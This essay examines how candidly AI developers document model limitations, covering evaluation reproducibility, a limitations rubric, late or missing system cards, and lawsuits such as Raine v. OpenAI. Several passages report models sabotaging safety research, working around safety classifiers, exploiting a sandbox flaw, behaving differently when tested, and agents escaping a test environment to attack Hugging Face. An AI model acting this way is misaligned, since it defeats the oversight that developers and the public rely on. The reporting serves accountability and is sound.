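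A test result is specific if it comes with enough detail for someone else to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Usually it lacked both the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

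Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median score was 10.7%, or three fields. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, because a completeness score depends on which fields the scorer chose and where the scorer looked. Much of the information about benchmarks came from a separate collection of automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a match in it. One of the fields that was empty for every benchmark was a new one that Reuel and colleagues had created for developers to fill in voluntarily.

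*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a smaller study focused on safety tests, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a set of reporting criteria called STREAM. All three were weak on example test questions and on elicitation conditions, the steps testers took to draw out the model's full ability. Without the elicitation conditions, a reader cannot tell whether a low score on a dangerous task means the model is incapable or the testers did not try very hard.

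### One limitation written four ways

The ES-Trace questions can be adapted to limitations. This rubric gives one point for each "yes" and stops at the first "no":

1. Does the card acknowledge that the model can fail at this kind of task?
2. Does it say what goes wrong?
3. Does it say under what conditions?
4. Does it say how often?
5. Could an outsider repeat the test from the description?

Suppose a developer sells a model that summarises patient records, and its tests show that summaries of long records sometimes leave out drug allergies. The developer could handle this in four ways.

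| Level | What the card says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about errors in summaries | 0 |
| Boilerplate | "Summaries may contain errors. Users should verify important information." | 1 |
| Specific | "When a patient record is longer than 20 pages, the summary sometimes leaves out drug allergies." | 3 |
| Specific, with rate and test conditions | "We tested 400 synthetic English records of 20 to 40 pages, each with one drug allergy on the first page. The summary left out the allergy in 36 cases (9%). For 400 records of under five pages, it did so in four cases (1%). We ran each record once at default settings, and we publish the records and prompt with this card. We have not tested other languages." | 5 |

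If a card has just the boilerplate, a hospital's only option is to check every summary in full, which defeats the purpose of buying the model. If the card describes the specific limitation, the hospital knows to check allergies in long records. If it also gives the failure rate, a hospital that summarises 1,000 long records a week can expect about 90 omissions and decide whether to split the records or stop using the model for them. The sample size matters too, because 36 failures in 400 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 12%.

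Real disclosures can be scored in the same way. Google DeepMind's boilerplate about hallucinations in Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 2 points at most, because it identifies a type of error but not the conditions under which it occurs. Anthropic's figure for how often its model worked around safety classifiers scores 4, because Anthropic describes the behaviour and the setting and gives an upper limit on the rate, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

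A serious weakness of the rubric is that a scorer can penalize an omission only if they already know about the fault, as they do with the missing allergy warning in the invented example. Someone who scores only the limitations listed in a card would give full marks to a developer that described one trivial fault in perfect detail and hid ten serious ones. The scorer therefore needs a list of likely failures compiled independently of the card, for example from incident reports or the cards of similar models.

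Precision can also mislead. A made-up rate scores as high as an honest one, and even an honest rate may be wrong outside the test, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic has reported this problem in its own evaluations.

### Checking the developer's documents against each other

A developer usually describes the same model in several public places, so readers can compare the descriptions. Xu and colleagues found that the card for Code Llama, a model from Meta, gives training emissions of 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the technical paper gives 228.55. The mismatch is innocent, because the card covers nine models and the paper covers twelve. Meta updated the paper after releasing a larger version.

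Several other mismatches were similar. The StarCoder2 paper reports emissions for the two smaller models, with figures for the largest to follow, but an auditor who follows the link from the largest model's card could easily credit that card with the disclosure. Two cards for Qwen models link to repositories that now describe a newer generation. A disagreement between documents is a reason to ask the developer about it, but is poor evidence of concealment by itself. Agreement also proves little, since a developer can leave the same fault out of every document.

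Comparing a model's documents with those of its predecessor can show what a developer has stopped disclosing. The technical reports for the first two generations of OLMo, an open model, include the emissions from training, but the report for the third does not. The cards gave no emissions for any generation, so an audit of the cards alone would have missed the change. Xu and colleagues compared 16 pairs of successive releases, looking for large changes in the score on any topic. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements in the cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents. Two of those 16 improvements came from a paper that did not describe the model being scored.

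Reviewers can also compare a card with its own summary. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* did this for a card more recent than any in those studies. The Norwegian institute also compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reports weaker resistance to malicious instructions and worse handling of self-harm. Simula objects that the card puts these findings beneath a reassuring headline. It also found that Anthropic no longer gave certain details about test material that had leaked into the training data, although Anthropic still disclosed more about this than the other two companies did.

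The seven-fold increase would score well on the rubric because the developer names the behaviour and states how much worse it has become. But a reader who stopped at the summary would get the wrong impression, so any scoring of long cards should record where a limitation appears as well as how the developer words it.

### Failures that outsiders find later

The most direct test of candour starts from failures that outsiders discover after launch. For each one, an investigator would check whether the developer knew of it when it published the card and, if so, whether the card disclosed it. Suppose outsiders find 20 failures in the first year. The investigator finds from internal records that the developer knew of eight when it published the card, and the card disclosed six of those. The developer's candour rate is then 75%. The rate excludes the other 12 failures because missing them reflects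 on the developer's testing rather than its honesty.

No one appears to have published a study that scores cards this way. Investigators would need dated test logs or internal messages, which usually become public only through lawsuits, regulators or leaks. The rate could also make a developer look more candid than it is, because outsiders tend to look for problems in areas the card already mentions and so would rediscover disclosed failures more often than hidden ones.

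The existing data are fragmentary. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party, which leaves nothing to compare. Of 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, 94 showed a gap above their 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may come from selective reporting, but differences in test settings can also produce them, and the published records seldom include the settings.

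Outside findings also appear in the cards, such as the sandbox flaw that a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, but the disclosure is a poor basis for a candour rate because the company chose which outside findings to include and knew that the partner was aware of this one.

### Long cards and long lists of limitations

Readers tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness. Yang and colleagues asked five people to rate 150 dataset cards on seven aspects and on overall quality. Longer cards scored higher for comprehensiveness, and comprehensiveness was the aspect most strongly associated with overall quality. None of the seven aspects was specifically about limitations, so a long card that listed no limitations could have scored well.

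A limitations section may include text that doesn't describe limitations. *What Limits Us?* (2026) classified what natural language processing researchers wrote about the limitations of their own work in about 16,000 papers. Three-quarters of the papers included suggestions for future work, 41% defended a limitation by citing common practice or outside constraints, and 29% included statements about how well the model performed.

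The length of frontier model and system cards has itself become an obstacle. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words each, and Anthropic's were the longest. Despite their length, the cards did not make the models easier to compare, because developers ran different tests and, where they used the same benchmark, often allowed the model different tools or reasoning effort. Some cards dealt mostly with capabilities, while others gave much more space to safety.

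Free Systems' *Model Cards* site condenses model and system cards into trading cards. It covers 28 models from nine developers and invites visitors to look for gaps in the reporting. The entry for GPT-6 Astra includes the length of the source document (28,000 words), an overall capability score, a few benchmark results, and a note that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. The format makes it easy to see what each developer reports, but a trading card has little room for test conditions, so anyone judging candour still has to read the original document.

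Counting the limitations in a card is no better than counting its words. The number a developer admits depends on how many faults the model has, how many of them the developer's tests find, and how many of those it discloses. Three invented developers could arrive at the same number in quite different ways:

| Developer | Faults in the model | Faults found in testing | Limitations disclosed | Share of known faults disclosed |
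|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| B | 20 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| C | 15 | 12 | 12 | 100% |

Developer A has the worst model and discloses only half of the limitations it knows about, yet its list is as long as Developer C's. If A disclosed everything, its list would double to 24 limitations. Its model would correctly look like the worst of the three, but A would also look like the developer with the most to hide. A complete card doesn't reliably indicate a good model either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak positive correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

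The share of known faults that a developer discloses corresponds to its candour, but the developer can raise that share by deliberately not looking for faults. If Developer A ran only the tests most likely to go well, found three faults and disclosed all three, its share would rise from 50% to 100% while its customers learned less than before. A public score such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index may also tempt developers to test less if it rewards what they publish regardless of what they looked for. Anyone using the share to judge an incentive would also have to record which tests each developer ran before and after the incentive took effect.

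## Keeping documentation intact under a launch deadline

The launch date partly determines how many of its model's faults a developer finds and how many of those it describes. Companies often choose that date before the model is finished. If training runs late and the date doesn't change, they have less time for testing and writing.

A launch deadline squeezes testing first, because most tests need a nearly finished model. Someone then has to write up the results, have colleagues check the wording, and finalize the text in time for it to go out with the model. If a tester finds a fault after that, the card leaves it out. Meanwhile, the engineers who know most about the model's failures are busy preparing it for customers.

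A bad finding also costs most to disclose just before a launch. In the earlier invented example, disclosure cost $2 million, exposure of a withheld limitation cost $30 million, and disclosure became worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed 6.7%. Suppose that describing a newly found fault properly would delay the launch by four days, at $500,000 a day. Disclosure would then cost $4 million and be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure passed 13.3%. After the launch, disclosure would no longer cause a delay, so the threshold would fall back to 6.7%.

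### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. In a Washington Post report that July, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

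OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The team had expected to be short of time, and in April it agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. It rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, to expect little time for its review.

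The fallback plan was a good idea. With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could have kept its launch date despite a bad result, so staff had less reason to play one down. But the plan covered only alarming results, and most of what belongs in a limitations section is less dramatic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* has since included the shortened testing among its allegations.

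A card can also be published on time and still rest on very little testing. TechBriefly (2025) relayed accounts from testers who had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. For o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, they reported having less than a week. OpenAI published the o3 card on launch day and stated in it that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and placed the model below the "High" risk threshold in all three categories it tracks. Judged by publication date alone, o3's documentation would rate well above GPT-4o's. Testing tools had improved since GPT-4, so a week may have covered more ground than before. Even so, a fault that takes two months to find will not be in a card based on one week of testing, even if the writer is honest. Developers should therefore state in the card how long testers had with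 the final version of the model.

### Late, thin and missing cards

| Model | Release | First card | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Testing was "squeezed" but sufficient |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The model was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None planned; some safety scores followed | It was "not a frontier model" |
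| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | August 2025 | No explanation known |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | No explanation known |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | 12 August 2026 | Same day | Corrected several safety results on 17 August |

The Gemini case is the best documented. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's 2 April statement that it had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". The article also notes that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

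The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages long and came out 22 days after the model. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until the model was available to everyone. Google called any suggestion that it broke its commitments "inaccurate". Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same month, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

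By 9 May, Google had added dangerous-capability results to the card. The March version of the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm. It responded by planning to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. A customer worried about security would have wanted to know about the result in March, but the published dates don't show whether Google knew it then. A longer report followed in late June, and in August Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay.

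Google's September 2026 card for Gemini 3.8 Flash contains the same boilerplate about hallucinations as the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reusing a sentence that colleagues have already approved saves time.

TechCrunch reported OpenAI's reason for publishing no card with GPT-4.1 (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). When the model later reached ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it resisted most human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), scoring 0.96. But it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind GPT-4o-mini and o3. Companies had been building on GPT-4.1 since April without a card they could check for this weakness.

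xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 with no card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Safety researchers at competing companies objected publicly. Futurism quoted Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the launch "reckless". A card followed the next month.

A year later, the delay was down to five days. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the launch on 9 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained that it came without a card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the same day as the model's release date in the European Union, so SpaceXAI may have timed the card for European rules rather than for its first customers. The card looks hurried, since its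 coding tests skip from section 2.7 to 2.9 and a reader cannot tell whether someone removed a result or misnumbered the sections. SpaceXAI issued a revision six days later.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) was on time, with the same date as SiliconANGLE's article on the release, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected its results on several tests, including those for harmful hacking requests and self-harm. The changelog lists the tests but omits the old figures, so readers of the revised card can't tell whether the model is safer or less safe than SpaceXAI first reported.

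Late or missing results are far more common among Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and 22 of those results came after launch. Many of the 857 are presumably minor variants, and the companies may have tested more than they published.

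By late 2026, the pace of releases had become a bigger problem than missing cards among the large American developers. Campsie and colleagues observed that most models now come with some form of documentation. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in a single week around the start of September, and Google had by then released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Google DeepMind's list of model cards includes all four, with the last two dated 20 days apart. A team on that schedule has little time to look for failures that the previous model did not have.

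### How a label decides whether a card is owed

Google and OpenAI each justified a missing card by citing a label they had given the release themselves. The pledges they had signed do not rule this out. In the White House commitments of July 2023, as Nolan and Kahn describe them, companies promised reports on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Each company decides which of its releases qualify.

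Google decided whether a model needed a card by whether it had left the experimental stage. Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports Google's position that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still "experimental" and that a card would come later. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) described this as a difference between Google and its competitors. By mid-April Google was calling the model a "preview" and making it widely available to American college students, who met the same faults whatever the label. A model can also go without a card altogether. Google DeepMind's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that the company released it "as an experimental model only".

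OpenAI's label compared GPT-4.1 with the company's reasoning models, such as o3, which beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the company's threshold for withholding a release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. A comparative label also makes it easier to exempt weaker models each time a new top model is released.

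Google also said that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that customised versions, which can behave quite differently from the original, would then get no published results of their own. Such versions have generally still had their own cards, at least, and Google DeepMind's list has separate entries for versions such as Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A separate entry may not contain much, though. The limitations section for Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, was one sentence long.

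Developers have a fair argument for some exemption. Letting a few outsiders try an unfinished model is a good way to find its faults, and writing a 200-page card for every variant would take time away from testing. A rule could depend on who has access to the model rather than on how the release is labelled. Once people other than staff and contracted testers can use the model, the developer would have to provide a short card listing the model's known failures, the tests done and the tests not done.

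Google's card of 9 May 2025 shows how short the addition for a minor update can be. For the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and entered "N/A" for the other dangerous capabilities. It argued that its alert thresholds were low enough for the March results to cover models developed before the next round of testing. Readers who don't accept that argument can still see which tests Google skipped.

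### Time, ownership and reward

Most accounts of rushed launches come from journalists and unhappy employees. Researchers including Chang and Custis (2022) and Heger and colleagues (2022) have interviewed practitioners about more routine documentation. Heger and colleagues asked 14 people at one large technology company how they documented datasets, and found the work largely ad hoc. The participants wanted documentation to fit into the tools they already used and to be automated as much as possible. They mostly did not connect the questions on a standard documentation form with the harms those questions were meant to reveal.

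*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a research review, found that practitioners can see the benefits of documentation but give it low priority when their employer offers no clear incentive. When they are short of time, they may rush it or cut corners. Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) described conflicting incentives and uncertainty about who was responsible for assessing risks. One research manager spoke of having to build datasets for adversarial product tests under time pressure.

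When engineers are too busy to answer questions, a card's writer canneasily rely on their notes instead. In *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study of the semiconductor industry, four participants complained of insufficient documentation, and one explained that it often left out the reasons for decisions. Another said that people write it mainly for themselves and close collaborators. The writer therefore has to interrupt the engineers, most often when they are busiest.

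These studies are small, and none followed a frontier model through its launch. People may also find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit they didn't want to record a fault. But the studies all found that documentation suffers when nobody's job depends on it, and a later launch date would not change that.

### Procedures that might help

No published study appears to have compared a developer's cards before and after it adopted any of the procedures below. The case for them rests on the launches described above and on reasoning about incentives.

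Requiring a card before release would be the most direct way to prevent late cards. Both companies had internal bodies that reviewed test results before a launch. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the model launched without a card. If Google had finished its tests by March, as it said, it already had most of the material for a short card, and waiting for one might have delayed the launch by days rather than weeks.

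The drawback of requiring an approved card before launch is that it gives the team a strong reason to write one that will be approved. The people checking the card should therefore ask whether it includes every known failure and missing test, and let others decide whether those failures are acceptable. A tested fallback model, like the one OpenAI had ready for GPT-4o, would make bad news less disruptive. Someone must also have the power to stop the release. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI violated its new safety policy soon after publishing it, when it released Grok Code Fast 1.

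A running log of limitations would spread the writing throughout development. Testers would record each failure when they found it, while they still remembered the conditions. For the invented model that summarises patient records, an entry might read: "3 March, version 0.7. Omits drug allergies in about one in ten records over 20 pages. Not fixed." The card's writer would then start from a list instead of a round of interviews. An auditor could also compare the log with the card to calculate what share of known faults the developer disclosed.

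Software could fill in the version, settings and failure rate, but people would still have to judge which failures matter to customers. A court could later demand a log as evidence, and staff who worry about this may report faults only in conversation. The log could also fill up with trivial entries, and two participants in the semiconductor study said colleagues ignored the documentation they already had.

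The company could also give the card to a writer who does not report to the product team, so that the writer's pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. Google already separates some of its testing this way. Evaluators outside the model development team run what it calls assurance evaluations and share only high-level findings with the team, so that developers cannot tune the model to the test questions. An outside writer will know less about the model than its developers do, and will need access to the log and guaranteed time with the engineers. The writer may also still feel pressure as an employee of the company that wants to launch.

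Having a named person sign the card would make clear who is responsible. The signer should attest to something specific, such as "I have read the log, and this card includes every failure rated serious." The signer also needs the authority to postpone the launch, because otherwise the signature mainly gives the company someone to blame. A hurried signature still provides little assurance, and a signer who fears personal blame may add disclaimers instead of details.

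Developers could give employees the right to attach an objection to a card they disagree with. Some OpenAI staff thought GPT-4o's testing was rushed, but readers learned this only in July 2024, two months after launch, because those staff spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. A short note in a card published at launch would have told customers sooner. Even an unsigned objection can be risky, because colleagues on a small team may guess who wrote it. A card without objections would therefore be poor evidence that everyone agreed.

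Dated revisions are the only one of these procedures that can record what a developer learns after launch, such as the alignment-test limitations that OpenAI added to its GPT-6 Astra card after six days. They also make it easier to launch first and document later, and they can hide the delay. Google DeepMind's list gives only the latest date for each card, so it shows Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025 and doesn't show that the model spent 22 days without a card.

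To prevent this, a developer could keep every version of its documentation online, print old figures beside new ones, and state in the first version when testing stopped. In May 2025, Google put results for the March and May models of Gemini 2.5 Pro in adjacent columns. Customers could see that the May model scored higher on a coding benchmark (75.6%, up from 70.4%) but lower on a mathematics one (83.0%, down from 86.7%).

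## How legal exposure changes what is written

A running log of failures and a card with dated revisions both record what a developer knew and when. Customers can use that record, and so can lawyers who sue the developer after an accident. This gives the developer's own lawyers a reason to cut admissions from a draft card. They also have a reason to keep the admissions in, because a company may be liable for failing to disclose a danger it knows about.

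In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the companies' own warnings about AI as proof that they knew of the danger. Within a week, the state sued OpenAI in the same court under the same statute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safe testing misled the public.

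### Admissions and omissions as evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. American courts make an exception for a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, so a plaintiff can show a jury the developer's system card without calling its author to testify. If the card describes the fault that caused the injury, it helps prove that the company knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

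Omitting a limitation supports different claims, for failure to warn and for deception. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew or could have known about, given the best scientific knowledge of the time. The state's Supreme Court set that standard in an asbestos case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). A developer that skips an obvious test still has this duty, although the plaintiff then has to show that the danger was discoverable. A company can also be liable for deceiving customers with a true but incomplete statement, such as a card that reports a perfect score on an easy test and leaves out a poor score on a realistic one.

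Courts have not settled how much of this applies to chatbots. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the current cases as an attempt to apply traditional product liability theories to a new technology. If judges decide that a chatbot is not a product, the strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness, would fail, but the negligence and deception claims would remain.

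California bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not cover strict liability, and many American courts do not treat a later test or report as a repair. A developer that retests an old model and publishes a bad score should therefore expect plaintiffs to use the score as evidence.

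Admitting a limitation in a model or system card adds less to a plaintiff's case than it first appears to. The plaintiff can demand the internal test records anyway during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

| What the developer did | Plaintiffs' chance of winning | Award | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and disclosed it | 50% | $40 million | $1.0 million |
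| Found it and hid it; the record surfaces | 75% | $100 million, including $60 million in punitive damages | $3.75 million |
| Found it and hid it; the record stays hidden | 30% | $40 million | $0.6 million |
| Never ran the test | 30% | $40 million | $0.6 million |

If the record surfaces in 80% of lawsuits, hiding the fault costs an expected $3.12 million, about three times as much as disclosing it. Hiding it is cheaper only if the record surfaces less than about 13% of the time. A developer that never ran the test does best in this example. The "could have known" standard therefore removes the reward for deliberate ignorance only if courts apply it strictly enough to raise the plaintiffs' chances in such cases to 50%. A company could also improve its odds by testing but keeping poor records, which is a reason to require logs.

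### The 73.5% in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, lists seven causes of action, including negligence, failure to warn and violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Its claims about OpenAI's knowledge and motives are allegations that no court has found to be true.

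Paragraphs 109 to 114 of the complaint allege concealment on the basis of a system card. OpenAI published the card for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost four months after Adam's death, and included scores for GPT-4o, the model he had used. According to the complaint, the card suggests that OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4o with single prompts, asking one harmful question and recording the answer. On that test GPT-4o scored 100% in a category called "self-harm/instructions". For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to conversations with several turns, and on those GPT-4o scored 73.5%.

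Edelson PC argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely on isolated prompts, and so "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" while concealing the danger. The firm also quotes a blog post, published the day the Raines sued, in which OpenAI said it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI discovered the weakness either in its shortened testing before launch or in the months that followed. Only dated internal records could show when OpenAI learned of it, and the timing affects how candid the company was. If OpenAI knew by August 2024, when it published the GPT-4o card, it left out a known limitation. If it learned later, the card may have been honest when written, and the failure was that OpenAI didn't update it. If it first measured the weakness while preparing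 the GPT-5 card, it disclosed the result soon afterwards.

The two scores are also weaker evidence than they look. If the newer test used harder requests as well as longer conversations, the harder requests would explain some of the 26.5-point drop. By the complaint's own account, OpenAI published the card with the scores 19 days before the family sued, yet the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after the lawsuit exposed its testing method.

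A developer could conclude that candour hurt OpenAI. OpenAI could have published only GPT-5's scores, but it included the older model's results, which showed researchers how much had improved and gave the Raines' lawyers their clearest numerical evidence. A cautious lawyer at a competing company might now advise leaving old models out of new tests. Readers would then lose one of the few ways to see what an earlier card missed.

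The other lesson is that OpenAI disclosed the limitation too late. The 2024 card could have said, "We tested self-harm requests only as single prompts. We have not measured how the model responds in long conversations." This would have admitted no fault and made it hard to call the perfect score an illusion. A customer building a service for teenagers would also have known what to test.

Earlier disclosure would have weakened the charge of concealment, but it would not have defeated the whole case. The concealment charge also matters for punitive damages, because California allows them for fraud and counts intentionally concealing a material fact as fraud. A warning helps defeat a failure-to-warn claim only if it reaches the people at risk, and few teenagers or parents read system cards. A warning also does not usually excuse a design that should have been safer. The plaintiffs could even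 have quoted the two sentences as proof that OpenAI knew of the gap and launched anyway.

On the facts alleged, the better lesson is to disclose earlier, because the 73.5% figure is damaging mainly in contrast with the earlier silence. But the staff who draft the next card may well learn to disclose less, since they can see when a complaint quotes a disclosure but not when a disclosure has prevented an allegation.

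The same complaint quotes an admission out of context. A member of the preparedness team called GPT-4o's testing "squeezed" but also defended it as sufficient. Edelson PC quotes "squeezed" as something the team "later admitted" and omits that the team member defended the testing. The complaint also reserves places among the defendants for up to ten unnamed employees, whom it accuses of contributing to "the concealment of known risks". Anyone asked to sign a card will want to know whether the company would pay for their legal defence.

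In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI's defence cites misuse of ChatGPT and limits on the company's liability, Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

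In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate Raine and 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (San Francisco court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026; MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026), and no court appears to have ruled on the concealment claim.

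### When states sue over assurances

State attorneys general can sue over a company's public statements without representing an injured person. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The eight states use the same outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Once lawyers have written an allegation about a misleading sentence, they can file it in another state at little extra cost. A developer whose half-truth is exposed may therefore lose several times as much as it would in a single lawsuit.

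California's complaint concerns OpenAI's testing rather than its chatbot. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside a test environment attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The state calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly broke its internal policies and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

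The state also uses OpenAI's warnings against it, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These general warnings did not protect OpenAI from a complaint about a specific assurance, and may have made its position worse. A company that publishes both "these models are dangerous" and "our tests are secure" gives investigators evidence that it knew of the danger and a claim they can check against its logs.

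According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state obtained that figure during an investigation in which, it says, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If the case produces a dated list of those incidents, anyone could compare it with OpenAI's system cards and count the known incidents that the company left out.

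Careful drafting offers less protection against the advocacy groups' lawsuit, because it challenges the technology itself. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They credit the defendants with having been "frank", but argue that the companies knew the risks, lacked a realistic plan to control them and carried on. They want a court order rather than damages. A developer could avoid supplying such quotations only by saying less about the risks it believes in, so using warnings this way threatens candour. However, a court may be reluctant to treat an executive's forecast about future technology as proof that a present product is unlawful.

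### What the frontier laws require

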